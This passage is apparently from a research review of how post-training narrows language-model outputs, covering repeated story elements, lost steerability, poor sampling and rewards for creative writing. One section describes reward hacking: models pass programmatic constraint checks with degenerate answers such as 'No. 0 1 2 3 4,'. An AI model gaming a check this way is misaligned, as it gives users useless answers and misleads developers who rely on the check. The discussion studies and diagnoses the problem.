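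| Version | Effective number of stories | Wins against base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.9 | – |
| Think, after SFT | 2.9 | 96.8% |
| Think, after DPO | 2.6 | 98.0% |
| Think, final | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.2 | 93.1% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 2.8 | 96.9% |
| Instruct, final | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| RL-Zero, six versions | 6.7–7.0 | 49–55% |

Nearly all the gain in quality came at the same stage as the loss of variety, so it is hard to keep both by leaving out a later stage. The Instruct line's broader data also helped stories much less than other tasks. Its SFT stage recovered a median of 40% of the diversity that the Think model had lost across all tasks, but only about 12% for stories.

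The result conflicts with that of Peeperkorn and colleagues, who found that DPO did more damage to stories than SFT. Both teams used models of the same size from the same developer, but the training data changed between model generations, which may explain the difference. The test may also explain it, because starting from fifty different human openings makes the stories differ regardless of the model's tendencies, which could hide some of the loss of variety that SFT causes.

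Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the Think models' answers are alike because the models reason before answering. Suppressing the reasoning raised the diversity of stories only from 0.199 to 0.245, which mostly supports their conclusion that variety does not return and the loss must be in the weights. But it doubled the diversity of summaries of Reddit posts, from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Those summaries also became much worse, winning 12.5% of comparisons with human-written ones instead of 38.2%, so much of the added variety may have been error.

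### Losing bad answers and losing good ones

A model can become less varied by making fewer mistakes. If a base model solves a problem correctly in nine of 16 attempts and makes a different mistake in each of the other seven, training that removes those mistakes will lower its diversity. This loss is harmless, unlike the loss of different correct solutions.

Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on tasks where a program can check the answer. They measured diversity across all 16 answers, then across only the correct ones. They count the part of the drop that also appears among the correct answers as genuine narrowing.

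The share was 83% on IFEval, a set of requests with explicit constraints such as a word limit, and 57–64% on mathematics. It was 38% on one set of short programming exercises and less than 10% on another. Researchers who call the loss harmful and those who call it quality control therefore both have examples to support their view.

A model that loses different kinds of correct answers benefits less from answering a problem several times. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each school mathematics problem raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%. It raised the final Think model's accuracy by only 0.4 points, because that model's 16 answers were nearly identical.

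No program can make this split for stories. IFEval comes closest, and most of the loss there was among answers that followed the request. But an answer can meet a word limit and still be bad, so the 83% probably overstates how many good answers disappeared. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that many of a base model's varied outputs are off topic or of low quality. Since the trained Olmo 3 models won about 97% of story comparisons, surely no reader wanted some of the base model's 6.9 kinds of story.

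### Metaphors the base model already preferred

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that models learn to converge on a few answers during pretraining, and that SFT only reveals and strengthens this tendency. They have to explain why base models look so varied, since base models were better at randomness than their post-trained versions in the study that West also co-authored.

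Fortier and colleagues first asked models from the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 families 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, after every stage of post-training. Answers to the same question were already very similar after SFT, with an average cosine similarity between 0.71 and 0.81, which rose to between 0.81 and 0.84 by the end of post-training. They call this increase modest, but in the two Tülu models DPO removed about a third of the variety that SFT had left. This comparison does not include a base model either.

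In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors of the form "X is a Y". None of the 30 concerned the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images that models usually choose for them. The researchers then asked the model for 100 metaphors on each topic. The model had learned only the format, yet it strongly favoured one image for most topics, such as a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia.

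The next experiment added one metaphor per topic to the training examples, with the request worded as in the later test. When the added metaphor used the model's favourite image, that image became more common, appearing in 48–92% of answers. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1–12%. In a test with food images, one training example described time as "a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", but the model still wrote about a river in 48% of its metaphors about time, and the sandwich did not become common.

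These results came from a method that trains a small set of added weights. When the researchers repeated the test by training all the model's weights, the food images appeared in none of the answers. The table shows how often the favourite image appeared in that second test.

| Topic and favourite image | Format only | One example with the favourite | One example with a food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time: river | 57% | 90% | 39% |
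| Nostalgia: photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
| Doubt: shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language: map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope: seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

Fortier and colleagues emphasise that the model never adopted the foods. The last column also suggests that the favourite image became less common for every topic after the food examples were added, falling from 79% to 32% for nostalgia. Five unusual sentences among nearly a thousand examples seem to have made the answers less concentrated, even though the model copied none of them. Some of this may be chance variation between training runs. The average fall was also smaller in the version with added weights, from 39% to 32%.

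The claim that SFT can't introduce a new image also has a limit, which the researchers found themselves. They varied the number of copies of a metaphor about time in the training set. The river metaphor took over with one copy, and the sandwich metaphor with five to seven, which is less than 1% of the examples. Developers' SFT sets contain millions of examples and could easily repeat one idea far more than seven times, though nobody has tested whether the effect depends on the number of copies or their share of the set.

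### What a prompt can bring out

Fortier and colleagues tested three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B, to see whether the preference existed before any fine-tuning. They used three kinds of prompt. A plain prompt ("Here is a metaphor about time: time is") produced varied metaphors, from a rubber band to a worm. When a list of three well-known metaphors came before the request, the answers clustered around rivers and thieves. Answers varied least after the opening "Sure! Happy to help", with Llama comparing time to a river in 87% of its answers and Olmo 3 comparing it to a thief in 85%.

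This shows that a base model can behave like an assistant without any post-training, but it can also behave in other ways. Llama wrote about a river 82% of the time when the prompt contained three common metaphors, and 27% of the time when it contained three less conventional ones. In the second case, most of the answers were spread over 26 other images, none above 16%. When the examples were about nature, Llama wrote about mist, seeds and fog.

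A document that contains three clichés will most likely continue with a fourth, so a model that gives a narrow answer is accurately imitating a narrow kind of document. After three unusual images, another unusual one is more likely. On this reading, pretraining teaches the model to write both narrowly and broadly, and SFT teaches it to treat every request as the start of the same kind of document. Fine-tuning can also change which answer is most common. Llama's base model most often called nostalgia a time machine, but the fine-tuned model most often called it a photograph.

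Some of this narrowness may come from text written by other chatbots. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge because its pretraining data contained more assistant-style text. If so, a preference that seems to originate in pretraining could come from an earlier model's post-training. The researchers did not search the pretraining data, although a preliminary check found that how often an image appears there does not by itself predict whether a model will favour it.

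Convergence is also easy to find in metaphors, because people called time a river long before language models existed and a one-sentence answer leaves little room for variation. Fortier and colleagues list the single task, the five topics and the small training set among their study's limitations.

### Elias and the lighthouse

Language models often reuse the same story elements without being asked to. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by giving simple requests such as "Write a story" to four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo Thinking model. Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of just 11 words, among them "lighthouse", "keeper" and the names Elias, Mara and Elara. More than half contained a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had someone called Elias.

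They then looked for these words in possible sources, including the published training data of Olmo 3. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Recent novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training fiction | Generated stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 1,495 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 |

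The two names are much more common in post-training stories than in pretraining stories, so the models probably learned them in post-training. The lighthouse is harder to explain, because it is only about twice as common in post-training fiction as in pretraining fiction, and then about 300 times more common in what the models write.

Of the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data, 3,053 contained at least one of the 11 words, so a model that simply imitated those stories would use one of the words in just under 4% of its own. Imitation therefore explains where the model got the names, but not why it uses them so often. The words appeared in 3.0% of the SFT stories, 8.0% of the DPO stories and 10.9% of the reinforcement learning stories, so they were more common in the data for the stages that select among answers. But Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred story in each DPO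 pair. DPO learns from the difference between the preferred and rejected stories, so if the rejected stories had just as many Eliases, the pairs gave the model no reason to favour the name.

Hamilton and Mimno also speculate that alignment training may steer models away from fan fiction and adult content, so that harmless stories about lighthouse keepers make up more of what remains. Much of the post-training fiction was fan fiction or had adult content, which Olmo 3 rarely writes. But to raise the share of lighthouse-keeper stories from 3.8% to 88.3%, training would have to make all the others nearly 200 times rarer, and many of those were harmless too. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, since the first describes Olmo 3's data and the second describes the output of four models, but avoidance alone looks too weak to explain the increase.

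No one has removed the 3,053 stories and retrained the model, so the tracing shows a likely source but doesn't prove a cause. A later study suggests that removing them might only change which names are overused. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models for *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. When models were given a list of overused names to avoid, they overused other names instead, and the share of names found in civil registries fell by more than half.

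Another method worked much better. A model first wrote the story with blanks for the names, then proposed five sets of names with a probability for each, and a program chose a set while penalising names that had already appeared often. The chance that two characters drawn from the stories shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. The models can evidently still produce plenty of names, and most of them fit the registries about as well as before, but training had made the models use a few of them by default.

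### Which findings can all be true

Most of these results are compatible if the stages do different jobs. Pretraining supplies both familiar and unfamiliar images. SFT determines the kind of document the model writes and can also supply particular names. Preference training then strengthens the model's existing tendencies, particularly if raters favour typical answers. How much variety it removes depends on how much remains after SFT. Kirk and colleagues' finding still holds as a comparison between RLHF and SFT, but the conclusion that the loss begins with RLHF should be dropped.

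The strong form of the pretraining argument, that SFT only reveals a convergence that was already complete, is harder to reconcile with the other evidence. If it were true, the choice of SFT data shouldn't have raised Olmo 3 from 38% to 62% of its original diversity. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* also reports that larger base models are more varied than smaller ones, but that the collapse after instruction tuning gets worse with size. Post-training therefore does more to large models than expose a lack of variety they already had.

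But one result supports the pretraining argument and isn't explained by the data argument. The Think and Instruct lines went through different SFT data and lost their variety at different stages, yet they ended at 38% and 34%, and for stories at 2.6 effective kinds each. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that data determines when and how sharply a model's variety falls to this level, but not the level itself. A shared base model with shared preferences could explain why the two lines ended so close together. So could the later stages, since the two DPO sets drew on the same pool of requests and both lines finished with the same kind of reinforcement learning.

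Karouzos and colleagues advise developers to draw SFT answers from more sources, but Fortier and colleagues doubt that more diverse instruction data would directly solve the problem. To settle the question, researchers would have to train copies of one base model on SFT sets that differ only in how varied their answers are, then put every copy through the same later stages. Both teams list this kind of test as future work.

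## How are models trained to follow instructions, and what does that cost in range?

The post-training stages that made Olmo 3's stories alike also taught it to follow instructions. Developers teach this with examples, preference pairs and programs that check the answer.

### Examples, pairs and programs

In SFT, the training answer to the earlier request for a lighthouse story under 300 words with no storm might be one calm 280-word story about an ageing keeper. The loss treats every feature of that story alike, so the model needs many examples to learn that the length came from the request and the keeper didn't.

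A preference pair can isolate whether a model followed an instruction. If a prompt asks for a story without a storm, and only one of two equally good stories complies, choosing that story trains the model to follow the instruction. This works for any instruction a judge can understand, including "make it melancholy". But if the chosen story also has the more familiar plot, the choice rewards familiar plots too.

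The third signal grew out of a test. IFEval, from 2023, has 541 prompts with 25 types of constraint that a program can check, such as word counts and required keywords. Program checks are cheap and consistent, so developers also use them as a training reward. If a request $x$ comes with $n$ constraints and $v_i$ is 1 when the answer $y$ meets constraint $c_i$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r(c, y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i(c_i, y)$$

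A lighthouse story that is short and calm but misses a third constraint, such as ending on a question, earns 0.67.

Models tend to learn particular constraints better than the general skill of following instructions. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, a successor to IFEval, and found that most models overfit a small set of constraints and generalise poorly to new ones. According to *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), IFBench has 294 prompts and 58 constraints that IFEval lacks.

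*VerIF* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Training on five types of constraint improved scores on most of the types in IFEval, including some that were not in the training data. The reward combined program checks with a language model's judgment, and both mattered. Without the language model, the IFEval score fell from 84.5% to 74.7%, even though a program can check everything in that test.

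A program can check a word limit by looking at one story, but judging novelty requires comparing the story with what others have written, and judging a model's variety requires comparing its outputs with one another. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, a web essay about the models of 2024, argues that benchmarks neither measure nor punish mode collapse because they consider each output in isolation. The constraint reward also scores each answer alone, so it does not penalize a loss of variety. On IFEval, most of the variety that Olmo 3 lost was among answers that met the constraints.

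### Passing the check without answering

A program that checks whether an answer meets a constraint doesn't measure the answer's quality. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) give an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. Language-model judges gave the model's ordinary answer to one request 9.33 out of 10. When the researchers added that the answer must contain exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passed the check but scored 2.00 with the judges. Among the frontier models they tested, those that met more constraints tended to answer the requests less well.

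To test whether training causes this, they trained small open models (1.7 to 8 billion weights) on the constraint reward alone. Averaged over five set-ups, the models went from meeting the constraints on 27% of IFBench prompts to 45%, while the quality of their answers fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

They explain the fall with Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid y, x)\; p(y \mid x)$$

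The first factor is the probability that the answer meets the constraint, and the second is how likely it would be as an answer to the request alone. The program rewards only the first, so "No. 0 1 2 3 4," gets a perfect reward despite doing terribly on the second. The KL penalty should discourage such answers, but the researchers used the common weight of 0.001. At that weight, the optimal model multiplies the odds of a passing answer over a failing one by $e^{1000}$, which outweighs almost any improbability. When they added a bonus based on the second factor, the models met the constraints on 35% of prompts and kept their quality.

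Some of the loss may be unavoidable, because test constraints can be contrived and a good explanation may not need exactly five numbers. But the constraint reward also made the models worse at following instructions that a program can't check. On three tests in which language models judge a wider range of instructions, the trained models beat their starting versions in only 14 of 45 comparisons. In reasoning mode, the smallest model's score rose from 51.5 to 55.1 on formatting constraints, the kind closest to its training, but its scores for wording, meaning and usefulness all fell.

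Instructions about style belong to this second group. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes FollowBench, one of the three tests, which covers content, situation, style, format and imitation of examples. FollowBench needs a language model as judge because code can't check most of these.

### Training a model towards one side

A request to adopt an unusual view is another instruction that no program can check. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested how well models follow such requests after training that favours one view in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers at opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions. In a question about travel, for instance, one answer favours settling the details beforehand and the other favours keeping the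 schedule flexible, which reflects different attitudes to uncertainty.

They trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of each dimension, which made twelve copies. They held back just over half the questions for testing, including all those about work and family, and put each copy through three tests:

- **Default:** the model answers with no guidance, and the researchers count how often it chooses the trained side.
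- **Steerability:** the prompt states a principle, such as putting personal choice first, and tells the model to answer by it. A question counts only if the model follows both that principle and its opposite.
- **Recognition:** the model sees a principle and both answers, and has to pick the answer that fits the principle, whatever it would choose itself. Again, it must be right for both sides.

The table shows average results for Llama 3.1. For the last row, the model had no answer options and explained its view in a few sentences. A language model then rated how far the text supported the requested side, from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

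| Test | Before training | After SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both sides when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Supports the requested side in prose | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

After SFT, the model chose the trained answer almost every time, even when told to take the other side. The results were nearly the same for work and family, which the training questions didn't cover.

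The loss was much smaller in prose. When the prompt asked for the side that training opposed, the rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so the model still argued for that side on average, but less strongly. It would write a weaker essay against its default if asked, but would almost always give the default answer to a multiple-choice question.

Dierking and colleagues also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini with KL penalties of different strengths. The model's default moved almost entirely to the trained side at every strength, but steerability stayed above 80% at the strongest penalty and fell below 25% at the weakest. A model can therefore have a firm default and still take the other side when asked.

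When Llama 3.1 was trained with RLHF, its default moved further as the penalty weakened. The model chose the trained side 52% of the time with a penalty weight of 0.2, 69% at 0.05 and 92% at 0.001. The researchers also reversed some of the preference labels to simulate a minority of raters disagreeing. When a quarter of the labels favoured the other side, the model still chose the trained side 93% of the time at 0.001, almost the same as with unanimous labels. With a 55–45 split, it did so 70% of the time.

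With RLHF too, steerability on multiple-choice questions fell faster under weaker penalties, but this pattern did not appear in the prose tests, where the final rating was 5.38 at a penalty weight of 0.001 and 4.31 at 0.1. The multiple-choice results for RLHF are also less reliable, because the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A and B, and after training the two together averaged only 13–41% of the model's probability. The researchers ran each configuration once, so they can't say how much the results vary by chance.

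### Can't or won't

A model may fail to take the requested side because it can't identify which answer fits, or because it gives its default answer even though it can. Dierking and colleagues found that most failures had the first cause, since the model usually failed the recognition test on the same questions.

They then trained the copies that had lost their steerability on recognition questions alone, where the model had to match an answer to a stated principle. This restored both recognition and steerability, and the default mostly stayed on the trained side, as the last column of the table shows. However, one copy chose its trained side only 35% of the time afterwards, and in another, only 21% of the prose answers were usable.

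"Can't" is probably too strong for the failure, because recognition and steerability don't always move together. Before training, Llama 3.1 followed both sides on 88% of questions but recognised both on only 76%, so it could follow both sides on at least half of the questions where it failed the recognition test. When the researchers repeated the SFT experiment with political questions from American opinion surveys, training models towards the majority views of very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans, recognition rose from 13% to 33% while steerability fell from 46% to 31%.

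SFT may instead have taught the model to pick the trained answer whenever it sees the two options, whatever the prompt asks. That habit would make it fail both tests. It would also explain why the model could still argue for the other side in prose, and why a little training on reading the question repaired the damage. Dierking and colleagues point out that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, and that their repair doesn't prove that lost recognition causes lost steerability.

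The experiment is deliberately one-sided, whereas developers train their assistants on many signals at once. However, Dierking and colleagues cite Sorensen and colleagues, who found that released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base versions across a broad set of tasks. The author-imitation contests are consistent with this finding, since expert readers thought MFA writers captured an author's style better than models given only a prompt did.

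### Setting the mix in advance

Recognition training helps when a user says which view they want. To control how often each view appears when nobody specifies one, Dierking and colleagues let the developer choose a pluralism target $q$, a distribution over views. They add a second penalty for moving away from it:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mu\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_\pi \,\|\, q)$$

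Here $p_\pi(s)$ is the probability that the model's answer expresses view $s$, and $\mu$ is the weight of the new penalty. If each answer expresses exactly one view, the best mix is

$$p^*(s) \propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-w}\, q(s)^{w}, \qquad w = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\beta}$$

where $p_{\text{RLHF}}$ is the mix that ordinary RLHF would produce. The penalty changes only how common each view is. Within a view, the answers keep the proportions that ordinary RLHF gives them.

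Developers can use the same formula to set the mix of lighthouse stories. With the earlier rewards and $\beta = 0.02$, ordinary RLHF produces about 1% keepers, 99% painters and almost no children. If the target is a third of each, setting $\mu$ to 0.02 changes the mix to 10%, 90% and 0.5%, and setting it to 0.18 gives 32%, 50% and 18%. With $\mu$ still at 0.18, reducing the KL penalty to almost nothing changes the mix only to 30%, 53% and 17%. Without the target, the same reduction would leave only painters. But the target controls only the shares of the kinds that the developer has listed, so all the keeper stories could still be the same story.

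The researchers tested a practical version on a model with 8 billion weights. They rewarded one side of one cultural dimension and set a target mix of views for another, using a language model to rate the view in each answer. In both runs, the model moved towards the rewarded side on the first dimension. Its distance from the target on the second fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in one run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the other. Because the target applies to all relevant questions together, a model can still answer any one question the same way every time. The researchers did not test whether such training preserves steerability, leaving that to later work.

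### Instructions that no single answer can break

Some instructions apply to a set of answers. If a user tells a model to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, a single answer of either A or B follows the instruction. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee gave GPT-4o this instruction in 200 separate calls, and it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B.

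In another test, the model was told to choose 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. It always answered 1. It followed the ban on 2, 3 and 4, which a single answer could violate, but ignored the even split between 1 and 5, which can only be checked over many answers.

Jang and colleagues measured the error by total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions equal. If the target is 70% A and 30% B, always answering A gives a distance of 0.30. On five such tasks, GPT-4o's average distance was 0.52 when it gave one answer per call and 0.03 when it listed the probabilities in a single reply.

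This comparison favors the description because the model only had to repeat a distribution stated in the prompt. A test with 100 questions from American opinion surveys is fairer. A single call asking for the percentage of people giving each answer came within 0.22 of the real results. With one call for each of 100 imaginary respondents, the distance from the real results was 0.46. In 57% of cases, an imaginary respondent asked the same question 50 times gave the same answer every time.

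Asking for a list of 20 samples in one reply also worked well, but the model wasn't really sampling. It produced the items in almost the same order every time, so it seems to have composed one suitable sequence.

The failure grows with post-training. For OLMo 2, the average distance from the stated distribution was 0.24 in the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after training with verifiable rewards. Extra pretraining didn't have this effect on Qwen2.5. A version pretrained further, mostly on code, did about as well as the base model (0.17 against 0.20), while the instruction-tuned version reached 0.54.

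Five models from other developers or later generations also missed the target, by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 tests. The size of the problem varied. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 in all 200 calls, while GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, only 11% of the time.

A model can therefore get better at following checkable constraints while getting worse at other requests. A developer who measured only IFEval and IFBench would notice if the model ignored a word limit, but not if it replaced an unusual view with the usual one or gave 200 identical answers when the user had asked for a mixture. The evidence for the two trends comes mostly from different models, so it doesn't show that the gain causes the loss. Yoon and colleagues come closest to showing both, because their constraint training raised one kind of compliance and lowered the other in the same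 models.

### When a detailed brief helps

Instructions can also widen the range of what a model writes. If a model tends to write about Elias the lighthouse keeper, a user can get a different story by asking for a different character, place and motive. A detailed brief also makes copying harder, because each added requirement makes it less likely that any story in the training data meets them all.

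Several benchmarks test models on stories written to detailed briefs. In one by Lech Mazur, described in Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*, each model wrote 500 short stories, each of which had to include ten assigned elements, such as an object, a setting and a motivation. Seven language models graded the stories on a rubric covering the writing and the use of the elements. The benchmark has since switched to comparing stories in pairs. Epoch AI froze its copy of the old scores at August 2025 because the new ratings depend on which models are compared, and it labels the benchmark "Flawed".

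CS4, another benchmark, increases the number of constraints step by step. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) explains that GPT-4 first writes a basic story, which the model under test revises to meet the constraints. A language model judges what share of the constraints the revised story satisfies.

Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed recent evidence in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*. They wrote 160 story briefs, such as one about an android on a spaceship who believes she is the last human alive. Six open models received each brief either all at once or one requirement at a time over five to nine turns. Language models scored only the final story, with no information about which method had produced it.

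| Measure | Whole brief at once | One requirement at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met (0–1) | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Structure and coherence (1–5) | 3.23 | 2.76 |
| Craft (1–5) | 3.04 | 2.80 |
| Originality (1–5) | 2.45 | 2.53 |

The models wrote better stories when they received all the requirements at the start. These stories had better structure even in the 180 pairs where both stories met the same share of requirements. When the ending is specified only in the last turn, the model can't prepare for it and has to attach it to a story it has already written. Three human raters who read 50 of the pairs also preferred the structure and craft of the stories written from the whole brief.

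The originality scores give the opposing case less support. The automatic judges gave slightly higher scores to the stories written in steps, and this gap grew to 0.36 points among the 180 pairs. The human raters leaned the other way, but their difference of 0.19 could easily be due to chance. The automatic judges gave both methods about 2.5 out of 5. Every condition included a brief, so the experiment can't show that having instructions makes a story more original, only how best to deliver them.

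How an instruction affects variety seems to depend on what it asks for. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compared ten prompts that asked for uses of an object. A prompt that banned titles and colons gave clearly lower semantic diversity than any other, though the uniform format may explain some of the difference. A prompt that told the model it was the most creative person led one model, Grok 4.1, to produce an unusually large number of highly original ideas.

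Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) argue in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* that fine-tuning does more than narrow a model's output. They found that it usually lowers the output's total uncertainty, but that the remaining uncertainty is more closely related to differences in meaning. After they controlled for length and other factors, the correlation between uncertainty per token and semantic diversity was nearly three times as strong in fine-tuned models as in base models. When a fine-tuned model gives two words similar probabilities, the choice between them is therefore more likely to affect the meaning. This makes token uncertainty alone a poor measure of lost variety, but the stronger correlation doesn't show that much variety remains.

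## Can creative quality and novelty be made a training target?

Because program checks can't determine whether a story is good, several teams have tried to build rewards for creative writing. Some reward a story's quality, and others reward how different it is from other stories. One team fine-tuned models on specially made examples instead of using a special reward.

### A judge that explains its verdict

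*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes RLCS, a training method that rewards quality alone. The model learns to continue a story from character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of what happens next. The reward comes from a second model, the judge, which analyzes two continuations in writing before choosing one.

Professional screenwriters compared more than 4,000 pairs of continuations, recording only which was better. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro analyse each pair and give a verdict twice, swapping the order of the stories. They kept only the pairs where both verdicts matched the screenwriters' choice, about 1,400, or roughly a third of the total. They then trained the judge by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to reproduce the analyses and verdicts for those pairs.

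The judge was then trained on the remaining pairs, and on new pairs for which several language models gave the same verdict in both orders. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one, multiplied by a weight that depended on the judge's uncertainty while writing.

| Judge's state | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Uncertain | 1.5 | 1.0 |

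The weights concentrate training on confident mistakes and lucky guesses. On 500 new pairs labelled by screenwriters, the largest judge agreed with the screenwriters' choice 68.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for Gemini and 54.1% for a conventional reward model of the same size. The judges beat conventional models by 13 to 14 percentage points at all three sizes tested. This is stronger evidence that judging taste takes explicit reasoning than the single strong model in *Beyond Correctness*. Some of the lead may come from the judge having learned what to look for from Gemini's analyses.

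The story model was a 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, already trained on about 30 billion tokens of story text. After SFT on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels, it was trained with GRPO. For each request, one of the model's continuations is chosen at random as a reference. Every other continuation gets a reward of 1 if the judge prefers it to the reference and −1 if not. Averaged over the choice of reference, the reward depends only on rank, so in a group of eight the best gets 7/8 and the worst −7/8, whether the eight are nearly identical or very different.

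Human annotators then compared stories for 300 new prompts. They preferred the trained model to its SFT version in 72.4% of comparisons and the SFT version in 17.5%. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 59.1% and 25.4%. Annotators also preferred the full system in 62.7% of comparisons with a version that differed only in using the conventional reward model for training, so the better judge did improve the stories.

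People judged the final stories, so the gain can't come only from exploiting flaws in the reward model. But the paper reports no measure of variety, and it is inconsistent about the source of the reward model's preference data. The main text describes the screenwriters' labels, while an appendix attributes the data to machine annotations by models such as Gemini and Claude.

*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that first writes criteria for the request, such as atmosphere for a scary story or warmth for a greeting card. The paper reports that its story model's ability to distinguish tasks that need an outline from tasks that don't "emerges" in training, but the reward directly trains this ability. A winning text scores 2 and a losing one −2, and 5 is subtracted if the model plans a short piece or fails to plan a long one. A poem that beats its rival but began with a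 plan therefore scores −3, which is worse than a losing poem written without one. According to the abstract, the judge agrees closely with experts, but the published agreement figures compare it with other companies' language models.

### Quality with constraints

A model rewarded for good prose may learn to ignore the request. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines a writing score with a check on constraints. The score comes from a conventional reward model trained on 200,000 human comparisons. For the check, a language model lists the request's constraints and passes a text only if it meets them all.

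The obvious way to combine the two is to average them. But a fixed average can still favour a well-written text that breaks the rules, particularly when most of the group breaks them too. RLMR leaves the scores of compliant texts alone and subtracts a penalty $\delta$ from the others. It sets the penalty separately for each group, so that every text that breaks a constraint ends up below the group's average by at least a margin $\gamma$. If the group has $n$ texts with scores $r_i$, $k$ of them break a constraint, and the best of those $k$ scores $r_{\max}$, the condition is

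$$r_{\max} - \delta \;\le\; \frac{\sum_i r_i - k\delta}{n} - \gamma \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \delta \ge \frac{n\,(r_{\max}+\gamma) - \sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

Suppose three lighthouse stories score 9, 8 and 2, and the second contains a forbidden storm. The average is 6.3, so ordinary GRPO would make stories like the second more common. With $\gamma = 1$, the penalty is $(3 \times 9 - 19)/2 = 4$. This lowers the second story's score to 4 and the average to 5, leaving only the first story above average. If every story in a group breaks a rule, the denominator is zero, and the researchers discard the group.

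The method can also reward mediocre work. If three stories score 9, 5 and 4, and the best one loses 6 points for containing the storm, the adjusted scores are 3, 5 and 4. Their average is 4, so training reinforces the story that scored 5. In that case the model learns to write duller stories that follow instructions, which a user with a strict word limit would probably want.

The table shows results for a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. Claude Sonnet 4 assigned the writing scores. For the win rate, Claude Opus 4 compared each answer with a reference answer that human experts had chosen as the best of six strong models' answers.

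| Reward | Writing score (1–10) | Wins against reference | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.14 | 3.9% | 83.4% |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 80.4% |
| Constraint check only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 82.8% |
| Fixed average | 7.13 | 6.4% | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6% | 86.7% |

RLMR did best on all three measures, although its answers still lost to the reference nearly nine times in ten. The results for the single rewards repeat the pattern that Yoon and colleagues found, where training on constraints alone made the answers worse. (The paper's text gives the writing-only score as 6.35, not 7.05, which would make that reward's gain much smaller.)

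The human evidence is less clear. On 200 prompts, annotators preferred RLMR to the writing-only model 45.5% of the time and to the fixed-average model 33.5% of the time, with ties allowed. The abstract reports 72.75% for expert comparisons, which matches neither figure. Much of the test is practical writing. In one example, the model must write a doctor's reply to a patient's thank-you letter, using one prescribed sentence to open and another to close. The writing-only model wrote a warm reply but left out the opening sentence, while the fixed-average model included both sentences but wrote formulaic text between them.

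### Rewarding distance from other stories

None of these rewards encourages variety. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, changed DPO so that unusual winners count for more. Their training data came from a Reddit forum where users post story ideas and others reply with stories, so each prompt has several human stories, and upvotes show which ones readers liked. The deviation of a story is its average distance from the other stories for the same prompt, computed from embeddings. The loss multiplies each preference pair by the winner's deviation weight $\delta^w$:

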